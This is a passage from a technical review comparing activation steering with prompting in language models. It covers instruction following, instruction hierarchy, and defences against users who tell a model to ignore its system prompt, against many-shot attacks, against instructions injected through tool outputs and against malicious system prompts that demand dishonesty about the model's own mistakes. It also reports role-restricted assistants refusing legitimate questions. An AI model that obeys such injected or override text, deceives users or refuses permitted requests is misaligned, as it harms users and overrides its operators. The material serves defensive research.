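The summarization study's combined results are hard to interpret. Both the vector and the prompt change between strengths 0 and 0.5, so the jump in sentiment could come mostly from the prompt. In one comparison, the vector alone at ±0.5 shifted sentiment by less than 0.25, and adding the prompt more than doubled the shift. Simple addition could also explain this advantage, which Braun and colleagues call synergistic. A prompt that moved sentiment by 0.3 by itself would be enough, and the positive prompt alone moved Llama-3.2-1B's sentiment by 0.35.

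To measure an interaction, the experimenters would have to run all three prompts at every strength, including the encouraging prompt at negative strengths. To show that the combination damages the text less for the same control over sentiment, they would have to compare summaries with equal sentiment, as Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at equal coherence. The experimenters did show that a prompt and a mild vector together shift sentiment further than the same vector alone.

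*CoCoEmo* (2026) extends this finding to synthetic speech. Adding a steering vector to a written instruction improved control of mixed emotions, generally without making the speech sound worse.

*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) tests all four conditions for stopping Llama 3.1 from overusing the personal details in its assigned persona. The prompt had the model reason before replying, and the steering vector came from the model without that prompt. Lower scores are better.

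| Dataset | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MBTI-S2Conv | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On PersonaChat, the effects almost add in percentage points, where addition predicts 0.69. Treating the scores as rates and adding the effects in log-odds predicts 0.62, and the combination falls short of that prediction. On the other dataset, the prompt adds nothing when the vector is already applied, so a developer using the vector there could drop the reasoning step and save the tokens it uses.

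## Using steering to make a model follow its prompt

In the summarisation and personality experiments, the instruction and the vector were separate sources of the same behaviour. A developer may instead want to use steering to make the model follow an instruction it often breaks, such as a length limit. The developer can build a vector from that instruction and add it to the residual stream, or increase the influence of the instruction's own words.

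### A vector for each instruction

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built vectors for rules that IFEval can check, such as answering in lower case or in JSON. For each rule, they averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token between requests with and without the rule, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u. On a new request, they added c × u at one layer and every token position.

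For format rules, the strength c varies from token to token:

c = z̄ − h·u

Here h·u measures how far the current activations lie along u, and z̄ is the average of h·u over requests that contain the rule. Steering therefore moves the current activations along u to the average for those requests. If a written instruction has already brought h·u close to z̄, c is close to zero, so the vector should contribute less when the instruction is present.

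A later retest by Heyman and Vandeputte supports this expectation. The last column shows compliance if the two effects added in log-odds.

| Model | Neither | Vector | Instruction | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 66.8% | 79.0% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 95% |

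When the prompt includes the instruction, the vector keeps about half its effect on Phi-3-mini and almost none on Mistral-7B. In the original experiment, Phi-3 was the only model where adding the vector to the instruction gave a statistically significant gain. Prompt Steering Replacement did better on all four models when combined with the instruction.

A separate vector for every possible length limit would be impractical, so Stolfo and colleagues built one vector for brevity and set its strength by hand. Raising the strength from 0 to 40 shortened one of Phi-3's film plots from 324 words to 23. They then added the vector to prompts that set a limit of one to five sentences, and compliance rose for every limit. The vector only makes answers shorter in general, so the prompt still has to specify the limit. This works well for upper limits because almost any shortening helps to meet them.

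A vector built from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely, presumably because the activations represent the forbidden word along with the prohibition. Stolfo and colleagues solved this by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. In one example, the model (Gemma-2-2B or Phi-3) used the word "step" despite an instruction not to, but avoided it after the researchers subtracted the vector.

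A single vector for obeying prompts in general would remove the need to build one for each rule, but the available evidence is discouraging. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), steering along a direction for compliance with prompts lowered IFEval accuracy from 30.3% to 15.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.9% to 9.2% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and raised it only from 28.5% to 30.4% on Qwen2.5-7B.

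### Giving the instruction more attention

Attention steering needs no vector because it works on whatever instruction the prompt contains. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant B to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer. This multiplies those tokens' weights by e^B before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If an instruction receives 10% of a head's attention, a multiplier of 5 raises its share to 36% and cuts the share of everything else to 64%.

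Their theory treats the instruction and the rest of the prompt as sources of competing rules. If m rules from the instruction and k competing rules apply at some step, the competing text has to push harder by roughly this factor to override the instruction:

(m × e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one rule on each side and a multiplier of 5, the factor is 3. The same calculation predicts that the boost also weakens text the model needs, such as the user's question.

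On Llama-3-8B, boosting attention to the instruction raised the success rate from 69% to 88% for instructions to express an emotion and from 86% to 93% for personas. It made no difference on question answering. Another method, SpotLight, guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention and did better on emotions, at 93%. But at a higher setting, a model instructed to be sad did not answer a question about how to define art and wrote only about being sad.

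*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a similar side effect. When the system prompt said to answer only in French, increasing a half-billion-parameter model's attention to the prompt raised the share of long outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. On a model three times larger, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to at least 56%, although much of this was filler after a story had ended. Too much attention to the instruction can draw the text away from the user's request while leaving it fluent, unlike an overly strong steering vector.

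### Rejecting steering that goes too far

A fixed boost applies equally to tokens where the instruction matters and tokens where it doesn't. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, decide at each token whether to accept the boost. Their method, DIRECTER, multiplies the instruction's keys in the KV cache by 100. Results hardly change for any multiplier between 10 and 100,000, so the method controls strength through the number of boosted layers instead. It first ranks the layers by how much boosting each one changes the model's activations, then repeats these steps for every token:

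1. Compute the probabilities of the next token without the boost. If the second most likely token is less than half as likely as the first, skip the boost.
2. Otherwise, boost the instruction in all layers and find the token that is now most likely.
3. Accept the boosted prediction if that token's unboosted probability is at least half that of the unboosted first choice.
4. If it fails the test, keep the boost only in the more sensitive half of the layers and try again. If no layers are left, use the unboosted prediction.

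Suppose the unboosted model gives "The" a probability of 40% and an opening quotation mark 25%. If boosting an instruction to use quotation marks makes the quotation mark the most likely token, the method accepts it, because 25% is more than half of 40%. It would reject a token with an unboosted probability of 10%.

The test treats a large departure from the unboosted prediction as a sign that the boost is too strong, without checking whether the boosted text is worse. It also limits how much the boost can help. The method can favour the instruction when tokens have similar probabilities, but it can't introduce a token to which the prompted model assigns a very low probability. A model that almost never follows an instruction should therefore gain little.

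The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. In the mathematics test, the model had to answer in a particular format, and the format and the answers were scored separately. PASTA is an older method that, in selected heads, reduces attention to everything except the instruction. Kang and Kim tuned both PASTA and SpotLight on IFEval.

| Method | IFEval | Correct format | Correct answer | Average, all tests |
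|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 77.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 78.5 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA | 80.0 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight | 80.0 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 81.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

PASTA and SpotLight improved the format but made the answers worse, while DIRECTER improved both. Worked examples in the prompt did as well as DIRECTER on mathematics, but they reduced scores on long lists from 63.4 to 55.5. DIRECTER's advantage was largest on tasks with several long documents, where it raised the score from 40.9 to 51.7.

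The rejection test accounts for much of this success. Without it, boosting one or two layers raised IFEval scores slightly, while boosting many layers lowered them steeply. The test also improved PASTA and SpotLight when added at their original settings. But when Kang and Kim boosted random prompt tokens instead of the instruction, IFEval accuracy still rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, so up to two-fifths of the gain may come from something other than emphasising the instruction. Gains were smaller on other models, from 0.3 points on Llama-3.2-1B to 3.2 on Qwen2.5-3B. Generation was about 16% slower.

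### Amplifying the system prompt in the output probabilities

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen a system prompt without changing any activations. They run the model twice for each token, once with the target system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then combine the two sets of token scores:

z = z_target + α × (z_target − z_default)

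At α = 0 this is ordinary prompting, and at α = 1 it doubles the shift in log-odds that the target prompt causes. For example, if the log-odds of a refusal are −2 (a probability of 12%) with the default prompt and −0.5 (38%) with the target prompt, they become +1 (73%) at α = 1. The method is close to the classifier-free guidance in *DIAL*'s comparison, except that the second run uses a default prompt instead of no instruction.

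On IFEval, α = 1 raised strict accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B by 8.5 points, from 71.8% to 80.3%. The other four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points, and the average gain over all five was 3.1 points. At α = 2, four of the five did worse than with ordinary prompting. Amplification also made the wording of the prompt matter less. On Qwen2.5-7B, five phrasings of the same rules scored between 57% and 64% with ordinary prompting and between 65% and 69% at α = 1.

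These gains don't show that the method is better than DIRECTER, even though both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval. Each team rewrote the prompts to separate the rules from the request, and before any intervention the model followed 71.8% of the individual instructions in one study and 81.5% in the other.

Larger changes appeared on OffTopicEval, which tests whether an assistant with a restricted role, such as a medical assistant, refuses questions outside that role. Some of the off-topic questions are disguised to look relevant. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

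| Method | Accepts relevant questions | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Contrast with default prompt, α = 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Contrast with default prompt, α = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Contrast with "overly helpful" prompt, α = 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

Contrasting with the default prompt also makes the model refuse many legitimate questions. In the last row, the second prompt instead describes an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. This raises refusals of off-topic questions by 45 points and refusals of relevant ones by less than 3, probably because the two prompts differ mainly in whether they enforce the role. But the model still answers about 95% of the disguised questions. The 45-point gain is also specific to Llama. With the same contrast and α, refusals of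 plain off-topic questions rose by 4 to 17 points on three other models and fell by 12 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Dong and colleagues found that the best α was higher when the prompt opposed the model's training to be helpful. When told to play a weak student, Qwen2.5-14B solved 91% of mathematics problems without amplification, 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. Its score as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2, so amplification partly damages ability. The method needs neither a steering vector nor a choice of layer, but it runs the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation.

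### When instructions in the prompt conflict

Strengthening an instruction is harder when the prompt contains another that contradicts it. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give priority to system messages, then user messages, then earlier conversation, then tool outputs. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside an organisation and an email, retrieved by a tool, that asks for them. The model should treat the email's request as data. In 2024, conflicts of this kind reduced GPT-4o's score on IHEval from 91.9% to 70.0%, and the best open-weight model tested reached only 48%.

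In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) used an ordinary steering vector to try to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system message when the user contradicts it. The model often ignores the system message in these conflicts, but when the prompt attributes one demand to a majority of people and a conflicting one to a minority, it is much more likely to follow the majority's. Zeng averaged the activations for each kind of conflict, subtracted the system–user average from the majority–minority average, and added the result to the model's activations, aiming to make it treat the system message as it treats the majority.

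Steering with the vector didn't make the model favour the system message over the user's. When the system message required the word "like" at least ten times and the user allowed it at most once, a strength of 8 produced 20 uses. When the user required at least ten and the system message allowed at most one, the same strength produced 339 uses in repetitive nonsense. Answers to a question about China's capital also became shorter whether the system message or the user had asked for brevity.

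Zeng concludes that the vector amplified instruction following in general. The evidence is weak, because it consists of a few examples, and in one test a random vector of the same length also shortened answers. Strong steering may instead have damaged the text in ways that happened to satisfy some instructions.

Zeng's measurements may explain why the vector failed. The directions that predicted which instruction the model would follow in system–user conflicts were nearly perpendicular to those for majority–minority conflicts, so a preference for the majority had little to do with the system's authority. Zeng also recorded the activations after the model had read both instructions, when information about them was already mixed. A vector added at that point has to produce short answers when the system prompt specifies short ones and long answers when it specifies long ones. It can do this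 only if the activations represent "obey the system" separately from the content of the instructions.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, avoid this problem by changing each instruction's contribution before the two mix. Their method, V-Steer, works on the values in the KV cache, which hold the information that attention heads copy from each token:

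1. Run the model over the prompt and note its most likely first output token.
2. For each attention head, calculate how much the system instruction and the conflicting user instruction each contribute directly to that token's score.
3. Select the heads in which the user instruction contributes more.
4. In those heads, multiply the system instruction's values by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25.
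5. Generate the answer from the edited cache.

Scaling a token's value vector changes only that token's contribution, whereas raising its attention weight lowers the weights of other tokens, because the weights must sum to 1. The scaling happens once, before generation starts, and adds about 1% to the time per token. The attention steering in the same comparison made generation 2.4 times slower.

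On Control Illusion, a benchmark of directly contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in English, V-Steer raised obedience to the system message from 4–18% to 70–92% across three models. Adding a sentence that told the model to always follow the system's constraint never raised obedience above 32%. Steering every attention head was slightly more accurate than steering only the selected ones, but it made repetitive, broken outputs about 14 times as common (0.29% instead of 0.02%).

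V-Steer depends on the developer to label which instruction has priority. With the labels reversed, it reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B followed a chief executive's demand over an intern's, from 42.1% to 14.9%. Zeng's earlier vector had no such labels.

IHEval covers a wider range of conflicts, and the study includes all four arms. The "prompt" arm states the order of authority in words. HieraCRO trains the model to follow this order. All scores are percentages. The additive estimate is rough because IHEval averages several kinds of score.

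| Model | Neither | Prompt | V-Steer | Both | Both, if additive in log-odds | HieraCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 45 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 29 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 49 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 62 | 65.2 |

The prompt alone lowers the score on all three Qwen models. When combined with V-Steer, the prompt lowers the score less or even raises it, and every combination scores 3 to 5 points above the additive estimate. Stating the order of authority may be more useful once the model gives the system message more weight. The combination matches or beats training on three of the four models.

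Training still works better than V-Steer against attacks. On IHEval's safety tasks, in which users try to get past a password check or extract the password, the best trained versions scored 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 61.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 75.4% and 46.3% for the best V-Steer results. On the tasks with tool outputs, Llama-3.1-8B scored below 10% even when no instructions conflicted, so we can learn little from its results about whether V-Steer protects against instructions hidden in tool outputs.

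The main version of V-Steer also needs the exact position of each conflicting instruction. A simpler version treats the whole system message and the whole user message as the two instructions, so it also weakens the user's question. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 66.1% to 57.6%. Multiplying the user message's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 limited the loss to 1.9 points and still raised obedience on Control Illusion from 6.8% to 60.6%.

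Even the main version of V-Steer can lower scores when the messages agree. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the two password tasks fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. A developer would therefore want to apply V-Steer only to prompts that contain a conflict, and would need a separate way to detect those prompts.

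## Steering against conflicting and hostile prompts

V-Steer settles a conflict between two instructions by strengthening one of them. A steering vector can also work against an instruction directly, by pushing the model towards something the prompt forbids or away from something it demands. In the log-odds formula, the vector's target becomes the more likely outcome when

b + s + a·m > 0

Here b is the model's default, s is the prompt's shift (now negative) and a·m is the vector's shift. This is only a rough guide, because some opposing prompts on Llama 2 removed most of the vector's effect instead of offsetting it. But it shows that the outcome depends on the model's default as well as on the prompt and the vector.

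### Asking for one library and steering towards another

Programming offers a harmless conflict in which it is easy to see which control won. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, asked three models for code in one language or library while steering them towards another. They used five pairs:

- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for machine learning
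- Python and C++
- STL and Boost, for C++
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for charts
- NumPy and CuPy, for numerical work

The steering vector for each pair of options was the difference between the mean activations for the two options, taken over the last few tokens of their prompts. It was added at every token, at the layer that worked best on neutral prompts, which mention neither option. A second model judged which option the code used.

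The vector often overrode the request when it pointed towards PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL or NumPy. Its effect was weaker and less consistent when it pointed towards Boost, Seaborn or CuPy. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed the strongest overrides and the largest differences between targets. CodeGemma-7B showed strong effects on several of the major pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern with more moderate effects.

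The models' defaults explain at least part of this difference. With neutral prompts and no steering, the models usually chose Python and NumPy and rarely wrote C++, Boost or CuPy. Suppose that the default log-odds favour NumPy over CuPy by 3, that a request for either library shifts them by 3 towards that library, and that a steering vector for either library shifts them by 5. Steering towards NumPy when the user asks for CuPy gives log-odds of 3 − 3 + 5 = 5 for NumPy, so the model chooses NumPy 99% of the time. Steering towards CuPy when the user asks for NumPy gives log-odds of −3 − 3 + 5 = −1 for CuPy, so the model chooses CuPy only 27% of the time.

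The vectors for rare libraries may also be weaker. A model that has seen little CuPy code may not represent it distinctly, so the difference of means would capture less of it. Comparing shifts in log-odds would separate the two explanations, because only a weak vector would reduce the shift, but Rahman and colleagues measured only the share of outputs that used each option.

The researchers also didn't check whether the generated code worked. When they raised the steering strength from 1 to 4.5 for the chart libraries on CodeGemma-7B, more of the code used the target library, but beyond a moderate strength the outputs became repetitive or incomplete. Overriding an explicit request probably takes stronger steering than shifting the output of a neutral prompt, so the outputs could degrade more when steering conflicts with the prompt.

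### A style that the system prompt forbids

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) presents a method meant to make a model's answers less useful to competitors who train their own models on them. The method changes the style of the reasoning, for example by filling it with technical jargon, while trying to keep the final answer correct. It is useful only if competitors can't undo the change by asking for plain language.

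They built the jargon vector from 200 pairs of answers by Gemma-3-12B, one plain and one in the target style, averaging the activations over each whole answer. The steering rule is

h′ = h + α × |h| × u

where u is the vector scaled to length 1 and |h| is the length of the current activations. In the main experiments, α was 0.03 at layer 20 and 0.08 at layer 25, so the added vectors were 3% and 8% as long as the activations. Steering stopped after 150 generated tokens.

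In the override test, a system prompt told the model to avoid jargon and use simple everyday English when answering school mathematics problems. The model dropped the jargon style when it came from an instruction, explaining plainly that 50 minutes is 5/6 of an hour, but when the style came from the steering vector, the model kept writing phrases such as "the magnitude of pecuniary remittance".

Ngo and Chattopadhyay give one reply for each method and no success rates, so their test shows that a steered style can persist despite an instruction that cancels a prompted one, but not how often this happens. The two replies also seem to answer different problems (one about babysitting pay, the other about saving for a wallet), and the steered reply opens with a broken phrase.

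Without a limit on steered tokens, a vector for irrelevant digressions made the model ramble and never reach an answer. About 1% of steered responses lacked a final answer when limits were in place.

### Keeping a concept out of the output

A company that wants to keep a topic or format out of its model's replies can write a rule in the prompt or subtract a steering vector. Wu and colleagues tested both, using RePS vectors they had trained to add or remove a concept. They kept AxBench's scoring but replaced the concept score with 2 minus that score, so that replies earned points for leaving the concept out. They also rewrote the users' requests to invite the concept. For the prompt defence, they had another model write a system prompt that told the tested model to avoid the concept.

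The prompt did better in all six combinations of model and layer. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, it scored 1.447, and the vector at layer 20 scored 1.100. When users told the model to ignore its system prompt, the vector did better, scoring 0.952 against 0.561 for the prompt.

These two tests differ in more than the attack. The first used concepts from AxBench, and the second used 20 rules about form, such as replying with emojis or writing only in Spanish. The next table uses the 20 rules throughout to make the comparison fair. Each cell gives the suppression score without the attack, then with it.

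| Model | Rule before the request | Rule after the request | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.924, 0.561 | 1.220, 0.320 | 1.124, 0.952 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.769, 0.427 | 0.815, 0.171 | 1.104, 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.774, 0.275 | 0.815, 0.135 | 0.960, 0.734 |

On these rules, the vector beats a rule placed before the request even without an attack, so part of the reversal comes from the change of task. The attack still makes the gap much wider, since the rule before the request loses between 39% and 64% of its score and the vector loses between 15% and 24%. The experimenters did not tune the vector's strength against the attack.

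The result depends on the layer. A vector at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.518 under attack, slightly below the prompt.

The vector's effectiveness also depends on the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, it was good at keeping out emojis, exclamation marks and particular languages, but poor at keeping out the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that emojis and foreign languages are further from the model's normal output, so their training examples provide a clearer signal. Another possible explanation, which would also fit the code results, is that the vector works better when it moves the model towards its usual way of writing. Removing emojis does this, but removing double line breaks moves the model away from its defaults.

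### Why larger models lost more of their prompt defence

Wu and colleagues attribute the larger losses to better instruction following. The company's rule and a user's request to ignore it both reach the model as text, so a model that gets better at obeying the rule can also get better at obeying the user.

Training can prevent this by teaching a model to put the system message first, as HieraCRO did in the comparison with V-Steer. The vector avoids the problem because a user can't tell the model to ignore an addition to its activations. The user can still add text that makes the forbidden feature more likely, which may be why the vector also loses some of its score.

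The trend with size is based on few models. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are different generations, and the Gemma 3 models could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128, which gives a reply more chances to break a rule. Comparing only the two Gemma 3 models avoids both problems. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, the loss rose from 44% to 64% for a rule placed before the request, but only from 21% to 24% for the vector.

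Placing the rule after the request was the better option for a prompt when there was no attack, but the worse one under attack, with losses of 74% to 83%. Wu and colleagues don't explain why.

In a many-shot attack on Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, a rule worked better after the request than before it. The prompt contained up to 200 example questions and answers that broke the rule. As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than a rule placed before the request and about as well as one placed after it. All the examples come after a rule at the start and counteract it, while a rule at the end comes just before the reply. For this test, the experimenters applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the prompt and to the reply.

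A developer who relies on a written rule would therefore need to know which attack to expect before deciding where to put the rule. With a rule at the end, the model also tended to repeat parts of its system prompt to the user. The vector held up reasonably well against both attacks. But the formula of Bigelow and colleagues implies that enough examples will eventually overcome a vector of fixed strength, and a test with 200 examples doesn't show how many it would take.

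### When the system prompt itself is hostile

In the suppression tests, the company's rule and the vector had the same goal. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, put the hostile instruction in the system prompt, so that the vector had to oppose it alone. They tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with two main kinds of malicious prompt:

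- **Dishonesty:** the system prompt describes a mistake that the model made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and tells it to deflect. The affected user then asks about it. Leaving out the mistake counts as dishonest.
- **Dismissiveness:** the system prompt tells the model to be cold towards users who describe emotional difficulties.

Each vector comes from the model's own replies under malicious and aligned system prompts, with activations averaged over each reply. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, is trained to separate the two groups. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction u, and its decision boundary gives a threshold t. A token looks misaligned if the projection of its activation h onto u, ρ = h·u, is below t.

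They compared three ways of using the vector:

- **Fixed steering** adds the same amount at every token: h′ = h + α × (μ⁺ − μ⁻) × u. Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average projections of the aligned and malicious replies, so α = 1 adds the gap between them.
- **Target steering** changes only tokens below the threshold and moves them all to the same projection: h′ = h + (T − ρ) × u if ρ < t, where T = μ⁺ + α × σ⁺ and σ⁺ is the standard deviation for aligned replies.
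- **Mirror steering** also changes only tokens below the threshold, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from it: h′ = h + 2α × (t − ρ) × u if ρ < t. At α = 1, the token ends up equally far on the other side.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the averages are 2 and −2, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The table shows where three tokens end up.

| Projection before steering | Fixed, α = 1 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 |
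|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Fixed steering pushes the last token far beyond the normal range, although that token needed no correction. The other two methods don't change it. They differ most on the middle token, which mirror steering moves only just past the threshold.

The experiments used much higher strengths than this example. For honesty, target steering used α = 36, though σ⁺ is based on averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. Mirror steering used α = 4, which moves a token past the threshold by seven times its original distance below it.

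### How much of the aligned behaviour came back

A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion. Herbster and colleagues later added a third malicious prompt, which demands insults, to test the methods on a problem they had not been designed for. For this prompt, the score measures the absence of toxicity. The percentages in the table show how much of the gap in scores between the malicious and aligned prompts each method closed.

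| Model | Malicious prompt demands | Malicious, no steering | Aligned, no steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dishonesty | 24 | 93 | 75 (74%) | 77 (77%) | 62 (55%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dismissiveness | 25 | 81 | 78 (95%) | 75 (89%) | 71 (82%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Toxicity | 20 | 89 | 85 (94%) | 83 (91%) | 79 (85%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dishonesty | 31 | 94 | 80 (78%) | 66 (56%) | 54 (37%) |
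| Qwen3.6-27B | Dismissiveness | 20 | 83 | 71 (81%) | 77 (90%) | 78 (92%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Toxicity | 21 | 92 | 86 (92%) | 92 (101%) | 93 (102%) |

Steering reversed most of the effect of the prompts for dismissiveness and toxicity. Dishonesty was harder to reverse, especially for the two threshold methods, because honest and dishonest replies overlap more in the activations and a threshold separates them less cleanly. Fixed steering still closed about three-quarters of the gap for dishonesty. The vector didn't have to supply any facts in these tests, because the system prompt describes the mistake that the model should admit.

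Much of this success came from steering the prompt tokens. When the experimenters steered only the reply, honesty on Llama with fixed steering fell from 75 to 38, and compassion fell from 78 to 62. Steering the malicious instruction probably weakens what attention heads copy from it. This might also help explain why some opposing prompts remained so effective on Llama 2, where the vector acted only after the prompt.

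The scores are probably somewhat too high, since the experimenters seem to have chosen the layer and strength using the same tests that produced them. They also built the vectors from replies to similar malicious prompts. Results on MASK, a separate benchmark that tests whether models contradict their stated beliefs under pressure, suggest that the honesty vector is useful beyond these tests. Depending on the method, it raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 75.5–81.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 76.0–78.8% on Qwen.

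Herbster and colleagues didn't test the malicious prompt with an added instruction to be honest, so their results don't show that a vector works better than a written correction. They also don't report scores for steering with the aligned prompt, the fourth combination of prompt and steering.

### What the correction costs

The vector acts on harmless requests too if the company leaves it on. Herbster and colleagues measured this effect with MMLU, a general knowledge test on which Llama scored 82.2% without steering. Fixed steering lowered the score by about 13 points with the honesty vector and 7 with the compassion vector. Mirror steering lowered it by about 3 points with the honesty vector and almost not at all with the compassion vector.

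Target steering lowered the score by 4 points with the compassion vector but by 16 with the honesty vector, a larger drop than with fixed steering. On Llama, many tokens in ordinary text fall near or below the honesty threshold. Target steering moves every token below the threshold all the way to T, even if it is only slightly below, whereas mirror steering moves such a token only slightly. This problem didn't occur on Qwen, where both threshold methods stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered score.

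Steering against toxicity caused the largest loss in performance on ordinary requests. Fixed steering at strength 3 restored a score of 85 on Llama, but in a separate test at a nearby layer, the same strength had a win rate of only 6% against the unsteered model on ordinary requests, where 50% would mean no loss. Target and mirror steering had win rates between 44% and 53% at every strength tested.

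In a game based on *Among Us*, some players have to lie to win. On Llama, steering these players towards honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The paper argues that the change reflects honesty because neither method measurably reduces ability, but its own MMLU result shows that target steering does. The mirror steering result is better evidence because that method reduced ability much less.

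Steering's side effects can also grow during a conversation. Herbster and colleagues ran conversations of five turns for dishonesty and ten for dismissiveness, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. All three methods kept the replies honest or compassionate to the end, but fixed steering caused the most repetition, and its text also became less coherent in the longer conversations. The share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. Mirror steering caused the least repetition, and in the dishonesty conversations its repetition across turns was close to that of the unsteered honest model.

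### What lets a vector override a prompt

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that when a vector fails to override an opposing prompt, rebuilding it from better training prompts won't help much. The paper compares vectors built from seven types of prompt for each behaviour. Vectors from the same data could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet the behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy with all of them. How the model represents the behaviour mattered more than the wording of the training prompts, so it may be better to choose a different target, such as a broader disposition instead of a specific fact.

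The developer also has to find a strength that overrides the unwanted instruction without weakening the others. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) shows that steering can weaken prompt instructions even when there is no hostile text. Models played users whose traits came from a profile in the prompt, and a judge ranked four steering strengths by how strongly each trait showed, with 1 the strongest. As the strength rose from 0 to 0.3, the average rank for referring back to earlier context worsened from 2.24 to 2.83. Some traits, such as giving thorough answers, hardly changed, but on average the profile had less effect. A vector strong enough to override a malicious instruction could likewise weaken a legitimate one about tone or format. Threshold methods should reduce this risk if ordinary text lies above the threshold.

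All these tests also assume an opponent who controls only the text of the prompt. Someone who can change the code that runs the model can remove the vector, and a user who can't do that can still alter the output afterward. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that a second model could rewrite the steered answers into plain ones, defeating much of the purpose of their method.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used a computer search to find text that, when added to a prompt, almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector for answering in German. An attacker might use a similar search to find text that pushes the activations against a defensive vector. The attacks in Wu and colleagues' experiments targeted the written rule, so a vector that withstood them could still fail against text designed to counteract the vector itself.

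A steering vector added for another purpose can make hostile prompts more effective. According to *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse fewer harmless requests reduced its resistance to jailbreaks by 35% to 55%, although it still refused harmful requests that were stated directly. A company that adds such a vector would need to repeat its jailbreak tests with the vector switched on.

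## How models and prompts resist steering

When an opposing prompt blocked a vector on Llama 2, the model favoured the prompt's answer from the start. A model can also follow a vector at first and abandon it partway through a reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, even though the vector was still acting on every token. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

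### Measuring recovery

The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each token:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

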